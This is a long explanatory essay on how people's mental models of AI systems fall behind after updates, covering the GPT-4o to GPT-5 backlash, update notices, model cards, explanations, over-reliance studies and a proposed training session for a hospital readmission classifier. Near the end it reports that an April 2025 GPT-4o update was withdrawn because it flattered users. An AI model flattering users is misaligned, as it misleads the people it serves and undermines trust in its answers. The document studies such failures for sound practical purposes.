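The differences in empathy were not significant (p = 0.115). The newest model was better at recognising when someone was in danger, but worse at avoiding harmful advice and at leaving medical questions to professionals. Both differences were larger in some conversations. When a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average crisis-detection score fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

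If these scores are right, the protesters were right that something had changed but wrong about what. They blamed a loss of empathy and missed two changes that matter more to someone in distress, one for the better and one for the worse. The mistake would be understandable, because nobody can tell from their own chats how a model would respond to a crisis they haven't had. People also tend to interpret a change based on what they already think of the company, as DeVito found on social media. One post in Lai's collection attributed the whole change to OpenAI's greed.

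But the scores are weak evidence about what the protesters experienced. A language model assigned them, using a product owned by the first author's company, and no human experts checked the ratings. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the full GPT-5 that the August protest was about. They also reached the models through OpenAI's interface for programmers, with their own short system prompt, so the test left out any effect of ChatGPT's own instructions on the tone. And all three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for a difference to show.

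A more basic objection is that the users may not have meant empathy in the clinical sense. Keeman and Keeman scored whether a reply recognised and validated the person's feelings. Two replies can both do that well and still differ in warmth, humour or length, or in whether they sound like the companion someone has talked to every night for a year. A user who wrote that GPT-5 was "cold" may have been describing its tone accurately. Lai's and Naito's findings support this reading, since many of the posts were about losing a companion.

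Keeman and Keeman's explanation is that GPT-4o was less consistent, so people remembered its occasional brilliant replies. Its empathy scores did vary a little more than GPT-5-mini's, but o4-mini's varied more than either, and people were never as devoted to it. The researchers say this is because few people used o4-mini for conversation. That is plausible, but the study included no users, so it can't show what anyone remembered.

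Opinions of the new models changed too. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) studied 668,063 Reddit posts about AI products and found a backlash around GPT-5, followed by a recovery around its successor, GPT-5.1. People may have got used to the new style, OpenAI may have improved it, or the angriest users may have stopped posting. Researchers could separate some of these explanations by showing former GPT-4o users unlabelled replies from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 and asking which feel warmer and which they would want in a crisis.

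## Telling people about the change: update notices and model cards

The simplest remedy for a stale belief is to tell people that the system has changed. A clerk who has been counting new cases together with old ones can then start a fresh count from the date of the update. But the clerk won't learn from this alone that the problem is with footnotes, and people who hear only that a version is new tend to infer what changed.

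### "A new model is available"

In their second study, Mohanty and colleagues told people about the change in face-recognition model that participants in the first study had failed to notice. They recruited ten active users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, the website they had imitated in the first study. In April 2023 the site had added the newer model and a button for switching between the two models' results. The users already knew the old model, and the researchers told them that a new one was available but not how it differed. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten photos with both models and kept a diary.

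Users preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27, and both together for 19. Much of the disagreement was about the number of results. One user got 574 faces from the old model and 17 from the new one, and found the longer list overwhelming. Another enjoyed the old model more because the right face might be far down the page. Both preferences are reasonable, since a long list suits browsing and a short one helps users finish the task.

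Their theories of how the models worked are harder to reconcile. One user believed that the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, another that it looked at hairstyles first, and a third that it focused on facial hair. Two thought the old model paid special attention to soldiers' caps. One decided the new model could read words written on the photos. Two found the old model slower, one of them because it "produced far more results", but both models took the same time to retrieve results.

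The announcement did at least prompt people to compare the two models. Nobody knows whether it helped them identify more soldiers, because the researchers recorded preferences rather than correct identifications. The users also knew which model was new, and some may have rated it higher because of that. Mohanty and colleagues suggest testing for this by giving people a worse model and calling it an improvement. These users could also bring back the old version with a button, which most people can't do after an update.

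### Notices after a failure, and upgrades that make things worse

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) tested how news of an update affects trust in a system that has recently failed. They asked 300 people to classify pictures with the help of a simulated AI. Half the participants saw animals and half saw shapes. Some pictures were easy, such as a cat or a triangle. Others showed obscure animals or invented shapes, so participants had to trust the AI or guess.

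The AI was correct on 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, some participants read a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or reported that its model had been updated. The rest saw no message.

On a seven-point scale, average trust fell during the bad run from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. By the end, people who had read the update message trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than those who had seen no message, and more than participants had trusted it before the failures. The promise worked no better than silence. All the messages opened by acknowledging the loss of trust and closed by hoping to regain it, so the update message probably owed its advantage to the news itself. (A six-second pause, added to make the update seem real, may also have helped.)

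But the AI was equally accurate in every group and did not improve from start to finish, so the notice raised trust more than the AI's performance justified. One participant wrote, "I trusted it almost completely again."

This result is about stated trust. Pareek and colleagues also recorded whether people agreed with the AI on each picture, but they don't report whether the messages affected this. They did find that the odds of people accepting the AI's answer on an obscure picture were about 1.6 times as high if it had just got an easy one right. A new version that handles a few easy cases well could lead people to trust it on hard ones in the same way.

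In that experiment, the AI did improve after the message. A notice could do more harm if the "upgrade" made the system worse, but few studies have tested this. The closest is a small experiment, *How does variation in AI performance affect trust in AI-infused systems*, in which 27 people gave three batches of ten commands to a simulated voice assistant for cars. Between batches, the researchers said they had upgraded the system, but its accuracy in each batch could be 50%, 70% or 90%, so an "upgrade" could make it worse.

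Participants' trust followed the accuracy of the current version, and the change from the previous version had no clear effect of its own. They evidently did not assume that an "upgraded" assistant was better when they could easily tell whether it had done what they asked. But there were as many possible sequences of accuracy as participants, and everyone heard about the upgrades, so the study can't show how much the word "upgraded" added to their trust.

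Updates are harder to judge when people can't see the damage they do. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained a software agent to collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves and then received an updated agent. One group got only a text notice. The others were warned that updates can make performance worse, then watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. Some watched them on the board where they had just corrected the agent, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

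When an update was harmful across the full set of boards, people who had seen the board with the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who had seen the familiar board chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The software had picked each update to fit the participant's corrections, so it often looked good on the board those corrections came from. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen. (The group with the text notice can't be compared fairly, because they had to accept every update. About 65% of those updates were improvements overall.)

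If an update notice includes examples, its author should choose cases where the old and new versions differ most, including some where the new version does worse. The cases that prompted the update are the most likely to make the new version look better than it is.

### What model cards and system cards contain

A model card gives much more detail than a notice. Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed the format in 2019, defined model cards as "short documents accompanying trained machine learning models" (quoted in Hatherley) that report test results under a range of conditions, including separate results for groups such as people of different ages. A card also covers the model's intended use and ethical considerations, according to *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The separate results are the most useful part for keeping beliefs accurate. They would have shown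 the hospital administrator that the new readmission classifier performed worse for elderly patients than it did on average.

Companies that sell access to large models now publish extensive safety documents, often called system cards. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish safety comparisons between versions. After an update, a comparison is more useful than a description of the new version alone. But the insurance office won't learn from a comparison of safety results that its summaries have started to leave out footnotes, and outsiders can't confirm that the document describes the version they are using. Abraham and Bucknall report that disclosure after release was among the weakest areas in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose.

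### Whether the cards work

A model card can improve someone's beliefs only if the developer fills it in, the person reads it, and reading it changes what they expect. There is good evidence only about whether developers fill in the cards.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 fewer than half of the models there had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table gives the share of cards with each section filled in.

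| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made the model, but users need to know where it fails. The evaluation sections tended to give results for a whole test set rather than for particular groups. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as "not intended for production". Such disclaimers may protect the developer, but they don't help users predict errors. The researchers found the sections by searching for keywords, so they may have missed some with unusual wording.

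A card can also go stale. Developers can revise a card whenever the model changes, which Liang and colleagues count as an advantage over academic papers, but Hatherley cites research that found developers often don't update their cards.

The evidence that people read the cards is indirect. One of the researchers on the Hugging Face study, a company employee, wrote detailed cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none. Over the next three weeks, weekly downloads rose by 29.0% for one batch of 16 models, while downloads of similar models without new cards didn't change significantly. Weekly downloads of the other 26 models rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for similar models without new cards. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in this batch. Even if cards attract users, a download doesn't show that anyone read about the model's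 limitations.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, came closer to testing whether information about a model's limits changes what people expect of it. They showed 418 British adults an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the result. Beforehand, one group saw no examples of the AI's work, while three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's answer. Participants then rated their trust in each assessment and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

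The warning about limits had a small and inconsistent effect. The researchers compared participants' case-by-case ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. The group with the warning differed significantly in calibration from the group without examples in seven of twelve comparisons. After adjusting for differences between participants, such as their general willingness to trust AI, the researchers found that the warning had no significant effect on overall trust in the system.

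Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had read beforehand, but their comparison exaggerates the difference. In their models, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, and the information added about 3%. They measured calibration as the distance between a person's rating and the AI's performance, and for most of the measures that performance depended on the set. Someone who answered 70% every time would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another without having learned anything. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the information added 5.4%. Participants also never found out which assessments were right, so they had little chance to learn from experience.

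These people were using the system for the first time, so they had no old belief to correct. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model card helps people who learned an earlier version predict the new one better or rely on it more appropriately. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) sensibly proposes issuing a new description of the system's behaviour with each new model so that users can update their mental models, but whether this works after an update is still unknown.

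### When nobody can explain what an update changed

Hatherley argues that updates make AI systems hard to understand in a distinct way, and calls this "update opacity". Even an expert can't work out why the current version answers a case differently from the previous one. People usually call AI opaque because nobody can explain a single answer. After an update, a doctor who has seen two different diagnoses for the same findings also has to decide whether the change is an improvement. The doctor may defer to the newer version because it is newer, or because comparing the two is exhausting. Not knowing what changed may also slow the doctor's adjustment to the new version.

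One objection is that human experts change their minds too, often without telling anyone. Hatherley replies that you can ask a colleague why their advice has changed, while a small update can change a model's answers dramatically for reasons nobody can question. A model can also affect far more decisions than one expert. Unexplained changes in human advice cause trouble too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many doctors became confused and distrustful because guidance on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons.

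Hatherley considers seven remedies and finds a drawback in each.

| Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Explain individual answers | The explanation is approximate and covers only the current version |
| Publish a model card | Developers may not revise it, and its comparisons may be too broad for a particular decision |
| Test the new version thoroughly | A more accurate system can still lead to worse decisions by the people who use it |
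| Explain why two versions disagree | Few such tools exist, and their explanations would also be approximate |
| Issue an "update card" listing what changed | This is impractical if the system changes every other day, and the card doesn't give the model's reasons |
| Make the new version compatible with the old one | This usually costs some accuracy, and is hard to measure for conditions such as sepsis that have no agreed test |
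| Use a model simple enough to understand | It may be less accurate, though researchers dispute how often |

Hatherley leans towards the last of these when the stakes are high. That is little help to an office that has already bought a large language model, so the update card is the more practical option for most users.

An update card could report changes in accuracy, training data, known biases, the error boundary and the system's general tendencies, such as whether it now diagnoses a disease more readily. Hatherley objects that such a card describes the model's general characteristics, not the change in its reasoning. But a doctor deciding which predictions to check mainly needs to know where the errors are. The reasons for the errors matter more in cases unlike any in the tests. For instance, if the new version fails on elderly patients because it misreads long lists of medicines, the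 doctor should also check its prediction for a younger patient who takes twelve medicines.

The objection about frequent updates is also weaker for a hospital that can choose when to install a new version, since it can combine several small changes into one update. A stronger objection is that more information can overload people who are already busy, so the card should leave out anything that wouldn't change what a reader does.

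### A notice for the hospital classifier

Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) show how to work out what to put in such a notice. They compared commercial AI services before and after updates and listed the groups of cases that had improved most and least alongside the overall results. In their example, a newspaper uses one of these services on its archive, so how an update handles historic photos matters most.

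The same approach works for the classifier that predicts which patients will return to hospital. In the invented test of 1,000 patients, the update raised accuracy from 95% to 98% but moved all the remaining errors to elderly patients. With an invented date, version number and age limit, the notice to doctors might read:

> On Monday 2 March, version 4 of the readmission classifier replaced version 3. It is worse for patients aged 75 and over. In our tests it was wrong for 20 out of 400, up from 4. It is better for patients under 75, with no errors out of 600, down from 46. From now on, please check every prediction for patients aged 75 and over, even if you used to accept them. You can stop routine checks on younger patients, but please report any errors you find.

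The notice gives counts because "better for patients under 75" could mean anything from a slight improvement to a perfect record. Even with no errors in 600 cases, the classifier's true error rate for these patients could be as high as about one in 200, so someone at the hospital should keep checking a sample. A real notice should also show which kind of error the classifier makes, because patients wrongly predicted to stay well may miss follow-up care they need, while the opposite mistake mostly wastes staff time.

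The hospital could instead announce that the classifier is "now 98% accurate". That is shorter and true, but it gives a doctor who accepts every prediction for elderly patients no reason to stop, and it might encourage other doctors to do the same. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) measured trust partly by how often people changed their own predictions to match a model's. It found that trust depended on both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed, and that the effect of the stated accuracy could vary with the observed accuracy. A doctor who has to wait a month to learn whether a patient has returned will see little evidence of the classifier's accuracy at first, and may have only the 98% figure to go on.

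The longer notice might also fail if doctors don't read it or forget it during a busy shift. The hospital can find out by comparing which predictions doctors check in the week before the notice and the week after. If they still check the predictions for younger patients and accept those for older ones, the notice hasn't worked, even if every doctor says it was clear.

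## Explaining the new version and practising with it

Doctors learn from the hospital classifier's notice which predictions to check, but one message may not change habits they formed over a year. The hospital could also explain the new version's predictions, or have doctors practise on cases that the old and new versions handle differently.

### What an explanation can cover

Most explanations cover a single output, and researchers call these local explanations. For example, the classifier might predict that a patient will return to hospital and show the two facts that contributed most, such as two admissions in the past year and a long list of medicines. A global explanation covers the whole model, for example by showing how much weight it gives each fact across all patients.

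To understand what an update changed, a doctor needs an explanation of the difference between versions. For example, the explanation could be that version 4 gives less weight to past admissions than version 3 did, so it now predicts that this patient will stay well. Without such an explanation, users have to compare the explanations they see now with those they remember.

### When the explanations change but the answers don't

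Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested how people react to such a change. Participants judged 30 cases with help from an AI model, which highlighted the two facts that had most influenced each recommendation. After 15 cases, the researchers announced that they were updating the model. The groups then received the same recommendations but different explanations. For one group, the new model highlighted the same two facts as the old one would have. For a second group, it usually kept one of those facts, and for a third, it almost always replaced both.

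In the first experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most of them knew little about. In two more, 394 and 412 people predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. People have opinions about loans, so the researchers could make the explanations more or less sensible. In one loan experiment, the old model's explanations were based on facts such as the month of the loan and the borrower's state, and the most heavily changed model's were based on credit score, income and loan size. The other loan experiment reversed this.

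The table compares people whose explanations changed almost completely with people whose explanations stayed the same. The numbers are in standard deviations.

| | Mushrooms | Loans: explanations became more sensible | Loans: explanations became less sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the explanations seemed to change | +0.20 | +0.42 | no reliable effect |
| How often people adopted the recommendation | no reliable effect | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |
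| Stated trust | no reliable effect | +0.27 | −0.20 |
| Satisfaction | no reliable effect | +0.38 | −0.39 |

(The 95% intervals for the mushroom figure and both trust figures just include zero.)

People who knew something about the subject said they trusted the model more when its explanations sounded sensible and less when they didn't, but they followed its advice about as often as before. A lender that surveyed its staff after an update changed how sensible the explanations sounded would see their trust change, and might wrongly expect their decisions to change too.

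People who had understood the old model noticed the change most clearly. Before the update, the researchers asked participants three questions about the model's patterns, such as what it predicted for a mushroom with a smooth cap and closely spaced gills. Only 27% to 29% of participants in each experiment got all three right, although the researchers had picked the first 15 cases to repeat only three patterns. Most participants therefore had no clear mental model for the new explanations to contradict. Someone who never learned how the old version worked will get little from an account of how the new one differs, and is better off with a description of the new one alone.

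Among people who had answered all three questions correctly, those who saw a bigger change in the explanations also tended to think the new model was more accurate. Wang and Yin suspect that people assume updates are improvements and take a big change as a sign of a big improvement. If so, a notice that emphasises how much has changed could raise expectations for no good reason.

The steady rate of adoption is harder to interpret. The recommendations hadn't changed, so it was arguably reasonable to rely on them as much as before, and nobody found out which ones were right. The experiments don't show what people would do if the explanations changed and the accuracy fell. But the explanations changed far more obviously than they would in most updates, so new explanations alone probably won't alter how often people accept a system's advice.

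### The dispute over explanations and over-reliance

A stale belief would do less harm if an explanation helped the doctor catch each wrong prediction as it came up. But for years, experiments found that people who saw explanations often accepted more of the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the answer. In its main example, finding a way through a large maze takes a long time, but checking a path someone else has drawn is quick. Most explanations of AI predictions don't allow such a quick check. A list of influential facts describes how the model reached its answer, but that process can look reasonable even when the answer is wrong.

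Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier studies and asked whether people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The combination did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. In the remaining three, people with the AI's help did better than either alone even without the explanations.

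The split is strikingly clean, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, knowing how each study had turned out. For instance, they counted written arguments for answers about long texts as verifiable in one study, where the arguments were interactive, but not in another. The distinction may be fair, but another researcher might not have drawn it before seeing the results.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea more directly by making the same explanation easier or harder to check, in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

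The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. Describing the same path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, at any maze size. In an exploratory test, 15 people solved the largest mazes with a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall. Each person saw three wrong suggestions, and none accepted any. A separate group of 114 people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

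Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to lose, and an explanation helps if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. The result with written directions best supports Fok and Weld, because only the effort of checking changed. But the task suited explanations unusually well, since every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. An AI system that misreads a contract, by contrast, may give a convincing reason for its answer.

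Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. Whether an experiment included explanations made no significant difference to either figure, and they suggest that the field give explanations less attention.

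This result and the maze experiments can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If most of the explanations were hard to verify, the average would hide a benefit from the few easy ones, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to look for effects that depend on a combination of factors. They also measured overall performance, which may stay the same when an explanation leads people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, even though over-reliance gets worse. The evidence so far suggests that adding an explanation usually achieves little, but one designed for quick checking can help.

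They also found that when people were better at the task than the AI, the two together did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone, perhaps because people who are weak at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule the AI. So if an update makes the AI better than the staff at a task, corrections that used to improve the results may start to make them worse, even though the staff are working as they did before.

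### Explanations from language models

A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, and experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed that a long justification easily raises people's confidence. This makes it even more important that readers can check the explanation.

A quotation from a reliable source is more useful. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted article that says so. The insurance office could likewise ask its assistant for page references, so that a clerk could check any figure in a summary within seconds. But page references wouldn't reveal exceptions that the summary left out, which have been the office's main problem since the update. The clerk still needs to know that the new version tends to drop footnotes.

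Chat assistants also let people ask follow-up questions, but this may not improve people's decisions. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested a simpler kind of interaction, in which people could change the facts of a case and see how the AI's prediction changed. The tasks were to predict whether defendants would reoffend and to guess people's professions from short biographies. Participants predicting reoffending found the AI more useful with interactive explanations, but their decisions were no more accurate. They were also more likely to fixate on age and race. Exploring a model may simply let people confirm what they already think.

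A more promising design addresses the mistake the user is likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), 628 people chose which exercise to recommend. Ordinary explanations gave the reasons for the AI's choice, while contrastive ones explained why it was better than the choice a person would probably have made. A separate model predicted the person's choice, and a language model put the comparison into words.

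People who saw the contrastive explanations improved more at making these decisions on their own than people who saw the ordinary ones, and were just as accurate with the AI's help. Comparing the AI's choice with a predicted human choice worked only slightly better than comparing it with a random alternative, and the difference could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning, and people learned about exercise, not about the AI.

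Even so, this format would suit an update, because experienced users tend to expect the answer the old version would have given. The hospital's software could explain why version 4 predicts that a patient will stay well when version 3 would have predicted a return. Another experiment would need to test whether this helps doctors find version 4's errors.

### Teaching people where the system fails

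Doctors can't verify a prediction about next month by reading an explanation of it, so they need to know which kinds of prediction to check. Fok and Weld would judge doctors' reliance on the AI by whether they rely on it where they can expect it to do better than they would. Similarly, experienced photographers leave the exposure on automatic but override it in snow.

The players in Bansal and colleagues' game learned a new error boundary by trial and error, and lost money while they did. They would lose less if they were told where the boundary is. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested this approach with 225 people, split equally between three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. A third of each group worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus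 a warning whenever an item was of a kind the AI often got wrong.

Each person labelled 30 items. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, but on only 40% of one group of five and 20% of another. These groups were made up of items such as very short reviews or photos of two similar woodpeckers. A typical warning gave the AI's accuracy for "this type of instance".

On the reviews, people who saw the warnings were about 14 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, and on the birds they were about 8 points more accurate. The difference on the satellite images was not significant, probably because people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. The warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task compared with seeing only the AI's answers, but each group had about 25 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

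People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on the woodpeckers than people with no AI, and the warnings removed this harm. On the reviews, people did no better on the flagged items with a warning than without one. They could have done better by reversing the AI's answers, because there were only two possible answers and the AI was wrong on seven of the ten flagged reviews.

Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know what to do with the warning. Someone who learns that the AI confuses two woodpeckers can look at the bird again, but a second look at a hotel review may not reveal much. The researchers recommend that warnings be short, cover only common or serious failures, and make clear what the reader should do. The warnings had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, so a survey would not have shown the improvement on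 the woodpeckers.

Warnings like these depend on someone having found the weak spots. The hospital found its problem because it broke down the results by age, but a system's errors may follow a pattern that nobody thought to look for. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) proposes using software to learn rules about working with the AI, express them in ordinary language and teach them to people in an onboarding session. A hospital could repeat this search for every new version, but it should test each rule on fresh cases before teaching it. If the software tests 100 groups of patients at the 5% significance level, about five will look unusual by chance.

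People can also learn about an update by watching both versions at work. In the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, people who saw the old and new game-playing agents on the board where their scores differed most were the best at rejecting harmful updates. After five updates, participants could earn a bonus by playing a final round themselves or letting the agent play. Those who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves, but only in the group that had seen the boards with the biggest differences. This pattern is better evidence of calibrated reliance than higher trust would be.

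However, that group was not significantly more likely to hand over than people who had watched both versions on the familiar board. The familiar board was also the better guide to whether an update had helped on that board. When it had, 89.8% of the people who saw the familiar board chose correctly, compared with 77.7% of those who saw the board with the biggest difference. Someone who uses a system for one narrow job may therefore learn more from a few typical examples of that job than from examples chosen to show the biggest differences. The participants had trained the agent themselves in a simple game, so the results may not carry over to doctors using a classifier they didn't build.

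### Warnings about problems people never meet

Even people who learn the new error boundary may forget it. Some evidence comes from a study of drivers, *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013). Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and a set distance from the car in front, but its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over.

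The researchers divided 51 drivers into three groups and gave each group a different description of the same system. One description was accurate, one left out the problems drivers would meet, and one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks.

A doctoral thesis on the research, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that all three groups' mental models became more accurate as they drove. Problems that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to fade from their mental models. The thesis also describes using a visual side task to measure behaviour, since drivers who expected trouble would probably do less of it. The accurately informed drivers cut back on the task when a difficult situation arose. Drivers who had not been warned did so only after the system had surprised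 them once. Those who had read about problems that never occurred were less watchful by the second drive.

This forgetting did no harm in the simulator, because the warnings that faded were false. The danger is that people forget true warnings in the same way. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, studied drivers on real roads. According to the thesis, 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. These warnings were true, but the limits that drivers did not encounter still tended to fade from their mental models. The sample was small, and repeating one route gave drivers little chance to encounter new problems, though many people use AI at work in a similarly repetitive way.

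The simulator results should reassure managers who worry that warnings will put people off. Trust grew steadily among the accurately informed drivers, even though they experienced the system's failures. Trust fell with each drive among those who had read the flattering description, and it did not recover. Unnecessary warnings lowered trust only at first. The thesis recommends giving full information at the start and regular reminders afterwards, especially about limits that people rarely encounter.

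### A practice session for the hospital classifier

Doctors who use version 4 of the readmission classifier could easily forget the warning about older patients. Suppose a doctor sees four predictions a week for patients aged 75 and over. Version 4 is wrong for one in 20 of these patients, so the doctor has a 29% chance (0.95²⁴) of going six weeks without seeing an error that would show the warning was still true.

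For the same reason, the hospital can't just pick practice cases at random. A random set of 20 predictions for older patients would contain no errors 36% of the time. It should choose cases according to how the two versions handled them in the invented test of 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Version 3 | Version 4 | Cases in the test | Cases in the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 and over | right | wrong | 16 | 5 |
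| 75 and over | wrong | wrong | 4 | 1 |
| 75 and over | right | right | 380 | 4 |
| Under 75 | wrong | right | 46 | 4 |
| Under 75 | right | right | 554 | 2 |

The five new errors are the most important cases because doctors following their old habits would miss them. The practice set also includes correct predictions for older patients, so that doctors learn to check predictions for this group rather than reverse them. The younger patients show doctors where they can stop routine checks. Some patients in each group should be close to 75, because patients far from the limit, such as a 90-year-old, are easy to classify.

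The hospital might add a few unusual cases, such as patients from a newly opened ward. Liu and colleagues found that people working with an AI sometimes predicted reoffending slightly better than the AI alone when the defendants were unlike those in its training data, but not when they were similar. A doctor's own judgement may therefore add most in unusual cases.

How the session gives feedback also matters. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, and later tested whether they had learned. People who saw an AI's recommendation with an explanation made better choices at the time but didn't learn, and people who chose first and then saw both didn't learn either. People who saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves did learn, and a repeat with 300 people confirmed this. Earlier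 research with the same kind of quiz found that people also learn if they answer first and then hear whether they were right and why. All these experiments tested knowledge of food, so they are only indirect evidence about learning an AI system's weaknesses.

The session could take about 20 minutes:

1. Ask each doctor how many predictions out of 100 version 4 gets wrong for patients aged 75 and over, and how many for younger patients. The right answers are about 5 and close to 0. A doctor who still has version 3 in mind will say about 1 and 8.
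2. Show a patient's record and version 4's prediction, but not what happened to the patient. The doctor either accepts the prediction or checks it and makes their own.
3. Reveal what happened and what version 3 would have predicted. If the developer knows why version 4 went wrong, add a sentence about it, such as "Version 4 missed the last three medicines on the list."
4. After all 16 cases, explain that the session contained far more errors than normal work does, and repeat the real figures. Version 4 is wrong for six of the ten older patients in the session, and without this step doctors might decide that it is useless for them.
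5. Ask the two questions from the first step again.

About six weeks later, the hospital should retest the doctors on 16 new cases in the same proportions, with no reminder beforehand, so it has to keep some of version 4's 20 errors out of the first session. Doctors should check all ten predictions for older patients, and the main result is how many each doctor accepts without checking. The hospital should also count how often doctors check predictions for younger patients unnecessarily.

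A doctor who checks the right predictions but still agrees with incorrect ones has a different problem, similar to that of the people who read the warnings about hotel reviews. Another reminder about age won't help, but the doctor may need to learn what to look for in the record. The hospital should also look at which predictions doctors check on the wards, because they may be more careful when they know they're being tested.

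The proposed session is based on experiments with other tasks, so the hospital should test whether it works. It could send the notice to every doctor, choose half at random to do the session straight away, and then retest everyone. If both halves do equally well, the notice was enough, and the hospital can skip the 20-minute session at the next update.

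## Briefing people on real failures

The hospital's practice session can cover only the weaknesses that its tests have found, and tests can miss serious ones. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that did well in testing, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that none of its pre-release checks tested for flattery. An incident briefing is a short account of a real failure, written for people who decide how to use or oversee a system. It can alert them to a kind of failure that nobody has tested for, and show them how a wrong answer led to harm.

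People can't learn how often a system fails from a briefing on one failure, because someone chose that case for being a failure. Suppose the insurance office's AI assistant leaves a flood exclusion out of a summary, and a customer buys a policy that doesn't cover the basement. A briefing about this would read the same whether the assistant makes this mistake in one summary in ten or one in ten thousand.

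Collecting more failures doesn't show how often they happen. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm. All three models labelled 147 entries, or 11%, as involving over-reliance. This doesn't mean that people over-rely on AI 11% of the time, because the database leaves out occasions when nothing went wrong and failures that nobody reported.

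### What students learned from an incident database

Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, tried out the database in one 80-minute class at Carnegie Mellon University, the first lecture of a graduate course on AI ethics. Each student read summaries of ten incidents, picked one that caught their attention, and noted who was responsible, who was harmed and what happened afterwards. Teams of four then looked for a recent incident that was missing from the database and submitted a report on it.

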